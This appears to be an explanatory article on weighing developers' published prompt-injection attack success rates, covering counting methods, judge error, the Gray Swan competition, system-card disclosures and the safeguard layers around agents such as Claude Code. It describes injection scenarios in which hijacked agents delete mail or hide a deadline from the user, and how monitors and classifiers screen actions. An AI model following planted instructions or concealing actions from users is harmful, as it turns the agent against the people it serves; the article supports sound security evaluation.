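# How much weight to give developers' reported attack success rates for prompt injection

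## What an attack success rate for prompt injection measures

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send email, run code or operate a web browser. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working for someone else, in order to make the agent act against that person. The attack is indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, a file or the output of a tool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an email assistant that deletes a user's messages after reading instructions a stranger hid in an online PDF.

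The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the PDF in a single input, and has to work out which parts carry authority. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the result "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to an old one in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

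Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, was already complaining about the confusion in March of that year. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request cleverly to get an answer that the model's training should have ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. Some tricks work for both, but as Kurakin and colleagues point out, the threats differ, and a model's record against jailbreaks can't replace a test of injections.

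Developers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the attacker reached the goal. Some publish the attack resistance rate, which is 100% minus the ASR.

### The parts of a test

The basic unit is the scenario, which consists of a user's task, an agent with tools, a place where the attacker's text goes, and a goal for the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with support from several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the body of one marketing message in the inbox and wants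 the assistant to mark a different message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attempt is one run of one injected text in one scenario, but the success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could try a text, see what the agent did, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Removing duplicates left 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by tries, which gives about 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

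The attacker's goal also varies from test to test. Gray Swan's scenarios have goals that would plainly harm the user. Kurakin and colleagues chose goals at random from tools unrelated to the user's task, and most are innocuous, such as getting an agent that is booking a tutoring session to log somebody's blood pressure. They did this because a model that refuses to send a stranger a password may have recognised a bad idea without noticing that the instruction came from the wrong place. A harmless goal tests specifically whether the model notices where the instruction came from. It also makes the rate a poor estimate of how often users would come to harm. Kurakin and colleagues do not offer it as one, though they note that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful attack.

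An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. CAISI counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only roughly half of those cases also met the conditions on the final answer, so its published rate was 8.5%. The 16% figure is more useful to a reader who cares more about harm such as deleted files than about concealment.

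The attack success rate also depends on how partial successes are counted. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of one agent, all scored by two different judges. The judges nearly agree on full successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but when partial compliance is included, one judge's rate is 7.6% and the other's is 12.6%. An attack can also succeed while the agent completes the user's task, so a user who checks only that the work got done would miss it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections that tamper with the user's own task, therefore scores the task and the attack separately in every run.

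Judges also make plain mistakes, and at low rates the mistakes can swamp the signal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic for tests that count single attempts. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. The rate one should expect to measure is then

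TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 1.9%, and more than half of the counted successes will be failures that the judge wrongly flagged. A judge's errors can also affect the compared systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Their examples concern jailbreaks, but the same calculation applies to any kind of attack.

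### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Even if everyone agrees on the goal and the judge is perfect, there are two natural ways to turn results into a percentage. The per-attempt rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Suppose a test has 10 scenarios with 10 attempts in each, for a total of 100 attempts. Attackers succeed five times against System A and five times against System B. The five successes against A all fall in the same scenario, while those against B fall in five different ones.

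| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Per-attempt rate | 5% | 5% |
| Per-scenario rate | 10% | 50% |

Systems A and B are equally safe by the per-attempt rate, but A is much safer by the per-scenario rate. However, half of all attempts succeed in one of A's scenarios. If that scenario is reading invoices, A is the worse choice for a company that wants an agent to read invoices. B has no scenario with such a high success rate, but an attacker who can try several times is likely to succeed in many more of its scenarios. Neither rate is enough on its own to show which system is safer, and a table of results by scenario would be more useful to the reader than both rates.

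The gap between the two rates can be much wider than in the invented test. In the Gray Swan competition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest per-attempt rate, 0.5%, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. Both figures can be true because participants made about 12,000 attempts, an average of more than 300 per scenario, which was enough for rare successes to occur in many scenarios.

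A per-scenario attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. The rate is usually written as ASR at k, the chance that at least one of k attempts in a scenario succeeds, which cannot fall as k grows. When CAISI repeated each attack in a set 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Readers cannot always tell from a figure's label which rate it reports. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), which tests customised versions of ChatGPT, defines its ASR as a fraction of attempts. But each attack ran three times and counted as a success if any run worked. If runs are independent, an attack that works one time in three would count as a success about 70% of the time. This way of counting is valid, but the result is not comparable with a rate for single runs.

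### Kinds of attack, and what they attack

A rate also depends on where the attacks came from. A static attack is a fixed text written before the test. Static attacks are easy to repeat and convenient for benchmarks, but Kurakin and colleagues report that the early ones had stopped working on new leading models by mid-2025, so a low rate against them is now weak evidence that a model is secure. A transferred attack is developed against one system and run unchanged on another, so it may miss weaknesses peculiar to the new target. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the tested system does, as a determined criminal's attack would.

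Real tests can fall between these types. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so the report urges caution when comparing results across models. An attacker trained against one family of models may do less well against another, making the second family look more robust than it is.

An attack success rate depends on the target as much as on the attack. A tester can attack the model alone or the product a company has built around it, which adds safeguards such as classifiers that scan incoming text, checks on the agent's actions, and rules about what it may do without asking. A rate measured on the product includes the effect of those safeguards, which a model-only rate leaves out, but it applies only to customers who receive the same safeguards.

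### Who uses the figures

Four kinds of reader have a practical interest in these rates, and they do not need the same thing from them.

A company choosing a model to build on will supply its own software and often its own safeguards, so it needs to know how the model behaves without the developer's protections, on tasks similar to those it plans to build for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that comparative testing can inform users such as these companies about the risks of the models they might adopt.

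A buyer choosing a finished agent needs the product figure instead. In 2026, VentureBeat described one developer's published rates as numbers on which security leaders could at last base procurement. A later VentureBeat article sensibly warned anyone planning to use a model directly through its API not to accept a figure that the developer measured on a product with all its safeguards.

An auditor estimating risk has the hardest job, because risk depends on how often attackers will try, how skilled they are, and how much harm a successful attack would do. An average over scenarios hides differences in harm. CAISI's 57% covered five attack tasks, including sending an innocuous email and running a malicious program on the user's computer, and the success rates for the five differed widely. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real use.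 Participants in their competition could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers. They therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems a little too strong, since better attackers with the same information might have found more successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also note that a low rate still matters when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

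A researcher tracking progress can use an artificial test, provided that it stays the same from year to year or its changes are recorded, because the trend matters more for this purpose than the level. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the figures this way. It reports that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time, although skilled attackers with 10 attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But if a test's attacks become outdated, the rate will fall whether or not the models have improved against new ones.

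Two attack success rates can be the same number but measure different things. Anthropic reports a rate of 2.0% for its model Sonnet 4 working in a web browser. This product figure, measured with improved safeguards switched on, is the share of individual attacks that succeeded when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also quotes 2.0%, for the later model Opus 5 on a benchmark of indirect injections, but this is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. The chance for a single attempt is 0.2%.

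Two equal figures of 2% do not show that the two systems are equally safe. Adjusting for the number of attempts alone would not show which is safer, because the attacks and the settings differed too. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison valid. The researchers set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the underlying quantities must be ones that it makes sense to compare, and each test must measure its own quantity accurately. Anyone comparing the two figures has to judge how much of this can be established from what the developers have published, and how much weight to give the figures where it cannot.

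## Recording what each developer's figure covers

Before comparing attack success rates, a reader should record, for each one, the model's version and reasoning setting, the surface (the setting in which the agent works, such as a browser or a coding tool), and whether safeguards were on. The reader should also record where the attacks came from, the number of attempts per scenario, and what the attacker could see. The remaining conditions to record are what counted as success, what the tester divided the successes by, the number of scenarios, who ran the test, and when.

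### How each condition moves the rate

A model's name does not fully identify what the tester attacked, because many models can reason in writing before they answer, and customers can often switch this reasoning on or off. SC Media reports that when the technology company Cisco attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages, the attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. Reasoning doesn't always help. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off.

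Developers also revise models without renaming them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A model's score in one system card (the technical document a developer publishes with a model) may therefore differ from its score in a later card.

The surface and the number of attempts can change the rate more than anything else on the list. Someone could accurately quote a rate as low as 0% or as high as 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, based on figures VentureBeat took from its system card. In a restricted coding environment, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time,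 or 57.1% with safeguards on.

The origin of the attacks matters because a model usually does best against the kind of attack it was trained to resist. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. That training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in the tests behind its published rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker of equal skill would probably achieve higher rates. In its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI guarded against this problem by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It describes no such precaution for its own prompt injection test.

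An attacker who can see more of the target should succeed more often. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attacker that sees only the system's text output, and contrasts it with one that can also use the system's probability scores. An attacker can use these scores to tell when a failed attempt came close, which is often not apparent from the text alone.

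A stricter definition of success lowers the rate, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Gray Swan competition.

The denominator and the number of scenarios need separate entries, as one of OpenAI's newest tests shows. In September 2026 the company launched dots, agents that run continuously and deal with a user's email and other apps without waiting for instructions. OpenAI ran 100 simulations, sending an agent 500 emails in each, 166 of them attacks by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.

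The true attack success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. If each of the 16,600 emails counts as a trial, the limit is about 0.02%. But the emails in one simulation all reached the same agent, which may have become more likely to resist after the first few, so they are hardly independent. If each of the 100 simulations counts as a trial, the limit is about 3%, and it applies to the chance that at least one of 166 attacks succeeds. The 3% limit is more relevant to a company that expects its agent to receive a steady stream of malicious email. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike the ones GPT-Red writes.

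The record should identify the tester because different testers find different things. Human testers, some from outside OpenAI, also attacked dots. They found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its policies in response. OpenAI still acknowledges known vulnerabilities, which it describes as hard to exploit and often hard to reproduce. A reader who saw only the zero from the automated test would not learn of these vulnerabilities.

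The date matters partly because developers change their tests. Anthropic has dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. VentureBeat judged Anthropic's reasoning sound, since indirect attacks are the greater threat to companies, but noted that the change makes results harder to compare from year to year. OpenAI has also retired two of its older tests.

### A record for Claude Opus 4.5

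Anthropic's browser figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is out of date, but it is a good example to work through. Anthropic published it in November 2025, when it widened access to Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its models operate a web browser. The text gives "a 1% attack success rate", but the chart shows 1.4%, so rounding removed more than a quarter of the rate. The record for the 1.4% figure is below.

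| Condition | What Anthropic's announcement gives |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | Claude Opus 4.5; reasoning setting not stated |
| Surface | Web browser, through Claude for Chrome |
| Safeguards | On, in an improved version |
| Origin of the attacks | An adaptive automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to be effective |
| Attempts per scenario | 100 |
| What the attacker could see | Not stated |
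| What counted as success | Not stated |
| Denominator | All attacks that the model encountered |
| Number of scenarios | Not stated |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic |
| Date | November 2025; date of the test itself not stated |

Recording safeguards only as "on" would leave out which version was used, and Anthropic tested two. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the ones Claude for Chrome had at its first launch, and 1.4% with the improved ones. Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.9% with the improved safeguards, slightly worse than Opus 4.5 with the same ones. A reader who compared that 1.9% with the 7.6% for Opus 4.5, knowing only that both models had safeguards, would wrongly conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was more resistant to attack.

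It is also unclear which attacks the denominator includes. Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment, its word for a scenario, and calculated the rate over the attacks "encountered by each model". This could exclude attacks on pages the agent never opened. The sample sizes are consistent with that reading, since they range from about 2,200 to about 3,200 across the chart, but the attacker may instead have stopped early in some environments.

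The sample sizes also allow a rough guess at the missing number of scenarios. If every model faced the same environments, with at most 100 attempts in each, a sample of 3,200 requires at least 32 environments. A rate of 1.4% on samples of this size means between 31 and 45 successful attacks. With exactly 32 environments, those successes might all have come from one, for a per-scenario rate of 3%, or from nearly every one, for a rate close to 100%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published figure rules out neither, which is a serious gap for a user whose work resembles one of those environments.

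Some details missing from the announcement may be in Anthropic's system card for the model, which has a section on adaptive attackers divided into coding, computer use and browser use. That section is worth checking before leaving a field blank. Anthropic filled the most important gap in its later card for Opus 4.8, which gives both the per-attempt and per-scenario rates in the browser, along with the number of environments (129) and the number of tries in each (10).

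### What the developers publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers and found that no two matched. Anthropic's 244-page card for Opus 4.8 gave rates for four surfaces. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score of 0.963 for attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. A higher score meant more resistance to attack, so 0.963 is equivalent to an attack success rate of 3.7% against attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

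Google claimed that Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure. Meta had published no card for a closed model. It had tested LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for other people's agents, on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result is useful to someone who plans to install LlamaFirewall, but it gives little evidence of how Meta's own models would fare in a product.

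OpenAI's disclosures have since changed the most. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, drops the connectors test because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to be informative. The card instead uses the test based on GPT-Red, on which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. Sol's score matches the 3.77% attack success rate given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

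OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether anything changed between the two models, because the tests used different attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the old test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.23% on the new one, but the similarity is a coincidence.

The card also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, which ran the competition described earlier. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra in coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra was tested with safeguards enabled but does not say whether Sol was. If Sol was not, some of the improvement comes from the safeguards.

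The score for OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, is harder to confirm. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the 97.13%, along with 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, to a blog's reading of OpenAI's card. OpenAI shows both results in a chart but doesn't state either number in its text, so the 97.13% is unconfirmed. It is plausible, since it falls between the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

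The figure for Luna is more doubtful. TechRepublic reports an attack success rate of 2.94% for the previous Luna, or a resistance rate of 97.06%. If the new Luna scored 95.80% on the same test, it would be worse than the old one, yet OpenAI claims substantial improvements for both new models. Cross also says the results were released on 7 October, but OpenAI added them to its card on 22 September. It would be unwise to rely on either of the blog's numbers without checking it against the chart.

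According to Anthropic's card, Claude Opus 5 improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways, and Google has described how human specialists look for new attacks on the version of Gemini in its office software. These accounts show that Google takes the problem seriously, but a buyer can't work out an attack success rate from them.

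The table combines VentureBeat's comparison with the later figures for Opus 5 and Astra. "Not stated" for Google means that the information was not in the Gemini 3 documents VentureBeat examined.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and 5) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 3) | Meta (LlamaFirewall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates | Opus 5: 0% in the browser; 2.0% on Gray Swan's test | 0.21% on OpenAI's test; 8.5% on Gray Swan's | Not stated | 17.6% without guardrails; 1.75% with them |
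| Surfaces | Opus 4.8: tool use, coding, computer use, browser | OpenAI's test: not stated. Gray Swan's: tool use, coding, computer use | Not stated | Agent tasks from a public benchmark |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.8: rates with and without | OpenAI's test: not stated. Gray Swan's: on | Not stated | Rates with and without |
| Origin of the attacks | Opus 4.8: adaptive automated attacker and human testers | OpenAI's test: GPT-Red. Gray Swan's: selected from its 2026 competitions | Not stated | Public benchmark |
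| Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: from 1 to 200, depending on the test | OpenAI's test: not stated. Gray Swan's: 1, 10 and 15 | Not stated | Single score only |
| Number of scenarios | 129 in the browser | Not stated | Not stated | 97 |

OpenAI's 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% are both attack success rates for Astra. OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts, which explains some of the gap. The attacks also differ. Anyone who quotes one of these rates should at least mention the other.

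iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds a third Gray Swan result, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon, from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. The other two rates are 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. Because the tester and the number of attempts are the same, these rates are much closer to being comparable than any in VentureBeat's June table. But they come from three separate publications, and a reader would still need to establish that Gray Swan used the same attacks each time and treated safeguards in the same way. Until then, the difference between 2.0% and 2.3% is too small to rank Opus 5 and Argon, though the gap between either of them and Astra is more suggestive.

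There are also newer models than those in the table. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, and Gray Swan's tracker includes Claude Opus 5.5. The table's rates may not apply to these models.

### One label for different threats

Even if all eleven entries are in order, the comparison can fail because testers use "prompt injection" for different attacks. OpenAI uses it for both indirect attacks and "direct" ones, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the company that built the product. Astra resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks. That test is worthwhile but, like a jailbreak test, it can't replace a test of indirect attacks. TechRepublic reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times as high.

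Cisco's 2026 study of 15 models is more confusing. SC Media reported it as a study of prompt injection and gave attack success rates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco tested "base models", which here seems to mean models without the protections a company would add in a product. It sent them 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 conversations, in which an attacker could try again after a refusal. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

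| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

As SC Media describes Cisco's study, the attacker talks to the model directly, with no third party involved. The attacker adopts personas, rewords refused requests, and splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The content sought includes hate speech and specialised advice. Cisco compares its approach with HarmBench and AILuminate, which test whether a model will produce harmful material. On this evidence, most of what Cisco measured is jailbreaking, so its rates should not go into the same column as Anthropic's browser figure or Gray Swan's results, even though the label is the same. This judgement rests on a press account, and Cisco's full description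 of its attacks could change it.

The study shows how much the form of a test can affect the ranking of models. GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 against single prompts and worse in conversations. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, though, each model had only about 97, and a gap between 24.7% and 16.2% could easily arise by chance. Nova Micro did much worse than Grok against single prompts and much better in conversations, a reversal far too large to explain by chance.

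Whether the same thing happens with indirect injection depends on the surface. The author of a malicious web page usually can't reply when an agent ignores the hidden instructions. Someone who emails an agent that runs all day can send another email, which is closer to Cisco's conversations. OpenAI tested dots for this reason, and included a version of the test in which GPT-Red rewrote an email after seeing how the agent had responded to the last attempt. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. However, each attempt faced a fresh agent with no memory of the earlier emails, so the test didn't cover an attacker who gradually wins the agent's trust.

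### Why a detailed figure can look worse than none

A developer that publishes detailed rates risks looking less secure than a competitor that publishes none. VentureBeat opened its June comparison by reporting that Anthropic had the highest published prompt injection figures of the spring. Attackers had succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. The article later argued that this figure was to Anthropic's credit, because the other three developers had published nothing comparable. Some readers stop at the opening sentence, though, and a manager who saw 31.5% for one developer and no figure for another might well choose the second developer's product.

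Developers can also make a rate look better without stating anything false. They can count attempts instead of scenarios, allow one attempt instead of 200, use attacks they already know about, or publish only the rate with safeguards on. Each of these choices has a legitimate use, so a low rate with few stated conditions should get less weight than a somewhat higher rate with all its conditions stated.

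Retiring a test can also hide bad news. OpenAI's score on its connectors test fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI then dropped the test because recent models had come too close to a perfect score. That is a sensible reason, and there is no evidence of any other motive. But the Astra card has no connectors score, so readers can't tell how far OpenAI's newest model has recovered from the decline.

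Developers have some incentives to publish attack success rates. Customers who ask for the rates give them a reason to do so, and Anthropic's low rates for Opus 5 brought it flattering coverage. But good results are easy to publish, so a developer's willingness to report bad ones is better evidence of candour. Anthropic has a reasonable record of doing so. Its card for Opus 4.8 acknowledged that the model had done worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

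Buyers could treat a missing rate as equal to the worst rate any competitor has published, so that any developer with a better rate would gain by disclosing it. This would probably improve disclosure, but it is a poor way to estimate security. Google published no rate for Gemini 3, yet its Gemini 4 Argon ranked first for resistance to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker. A buyer who had assumed the worst about Google would have passed over it.

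It makes more sense to treat a blank as unknown and ask the developer to fill it in. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for an attack success rate on the surface they plan to use, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. A large customer may get answers that never appear in a system card. If a developer refuses to answer even a customer who is about to sign a contract, that is a better reason for suspicion than the blank.

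## Separating the model's resistance from the software around it

VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for attack success rates with and without safeguards, but buyers also need to know what the safeguards are and whether they will be running. A prompt injection does harm only if the model follows the planted instruction and the software around it allows the resulting action. A developer can lower the rate by improving either the model or the software, and a single percentage doesn't show which one improved.

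### What can stop an injection

Suppose an agent is summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Protection can come from the model's training, its system prompt, a scan of the page, a check on the action, or limits on what the agent can do.

Training teaches the model to treat a web page as information and to take instructions only from the user and the developer. This protection is part of the model's weights, so every customer gets it. Developers often collect attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them, but a bigger collection doesn't always produce a more resistant model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes an experiment with two sets of working attacks, 7,132 from one automated tool and 4,282 from another. Researchers retrained one copy of a small model on each set,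 then tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks with known weaknesses. The most effective attack hijacked the model trained on the larger set 19 times, while no attack hijacked the other more than 11 times. The researchers suspect that much of the larger set repeated a few tricks in different words.

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It can warn the model about suspicious content, but the warning helps only if the model acts on it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to attach a similar reminder to files it read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after concluding that it no longer measurably improved security with any model.

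A scanner inspects the page before the model acts on it. Anthropic's scanners, which it calls probes, are small detectors that work from the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe that flags a page adds a warning to it but doesn't stop the agent.

A check on actions helps if the model follows the hidden text anyway. In Claude Code, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the web page or the agent's explanation, so the hidden text can't reach it directly and the agent can't argue for the action. Sending contacts to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the reason. Claude Code skips this check for actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Anthropic calls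 the combination of probes and classifier "auto mode".

Permissions and isolation can work even when nothing detects the attack. An agent with no way to send messages can't pass on the contacts, however persuasive the hidden text is. Permission rules set which actions the agent may take without asking, and a sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs. Claude Code can also ask the user to approve each action, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading closely.

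### What each customer gets

Except for training, these protections depend on the software that runs the agent, so two customers using the same model can have very different protections. The table shows the protections for three kinds of Anthropic customer.

| Layer | Customer's own software on the API | Claude Code through a cloud platform | Claude Code directly from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
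| Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Customer writes it | Claude Code's | Claude Code's |
| Scan of incoming content | None, according to VentureBeat | Ask the provider | Probes, in auto mode |
| Check on actions | Customer builds it | Auto mode, with newer models | Auto mode, unless switched off or unavailable |
| Permissions and isolation | Customer builds them | Claude Code's | Claude Code's |

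VentureBeat says that models on Anthropic's API come without the safeguards behind the company's browser figures. Anthropic says it runs the probes in many of its products, which is consistent with VentureBeat's claim but doesn't directly confirm it. A company building on the API should get Anthropic to confirm in writing whether the safeguards are included.

Cloud customers need to check which model they are using, because Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* lists auto mode on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only for newer models, including Opus 4.7 and later. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* first announced the feature as a preview for Team plan customers. It came to the three cloud platforms later, in early June 2026, and customers had to switch it on themselves. Claude's Chrome extension isn't available through these platforms because it requires a subscription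 from Anthropic, so someone using Claude through Amazon can't get one of the main products that Anthropic's browser test represents.

Even customers of the finished product don't all have the same protection. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode when a person uses them interactively. Automated runs start in manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval and hasn't received it. Manual mode may be just as safe, but an attack success rate measured in auto mode doesn't show that it is.

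### Switching the layers off

A tester can measure how much a layer contributes by running the same attacks with the layer on and off and changing nothing else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the company's earlier card for Opus 4.8 both give results of this kind. The table shows the results for coding and browser use, with reasoning on. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the result without safeguards.

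| Model and surface | Safeguards added | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Those in use in May 2026 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Auto mode, July 2026 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | Auto mode, July 2026 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

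All the percentages are per-attempt rates. The Opus 5 card defines the 7.03% coding figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded, though the Opus 4.8 card lists it under the heading "1 attempt", which could mean the attacker's first try. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, so 7.03% is an average over 8,000 attempts.

In coding with Opus 4.8, probes stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The number of broken scenarios fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15, because an attacker with 200 tries needs just one success.

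In the browser, the attacker had only 10 attempts per scenario, and the safeguards did much better by both measures. Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true per-scenario attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for OpenAI's email agents. That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

The safeguards helped least when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Probes reduced the per-attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. In the additional scenario, all 200 attempts failed without probes and one succeeded with them, which Anthropic reasonably treats as chance. Still, the better results from the browser tests did not carry over to computer use, and the test provides no evidence that probes would stop an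 attacker who keeps trying there.

The browser attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards to zero for Opus 5 with auto mode. How much of that drop is due to the model and how much to the safeguards depends on which change is counted first.

| Browser, per attempt | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

Switching to the new model first lowers the attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points, and then adding auto mode lowers it by another 3.7. Adding auto mode first lowers it by 31.4 points, and then switching models lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. Neither way of dividing the improvement is more correct, because the new model and auto mode stop many of the same attacks. The reader therefore needs all four rates, covering each model with and without auto mode.

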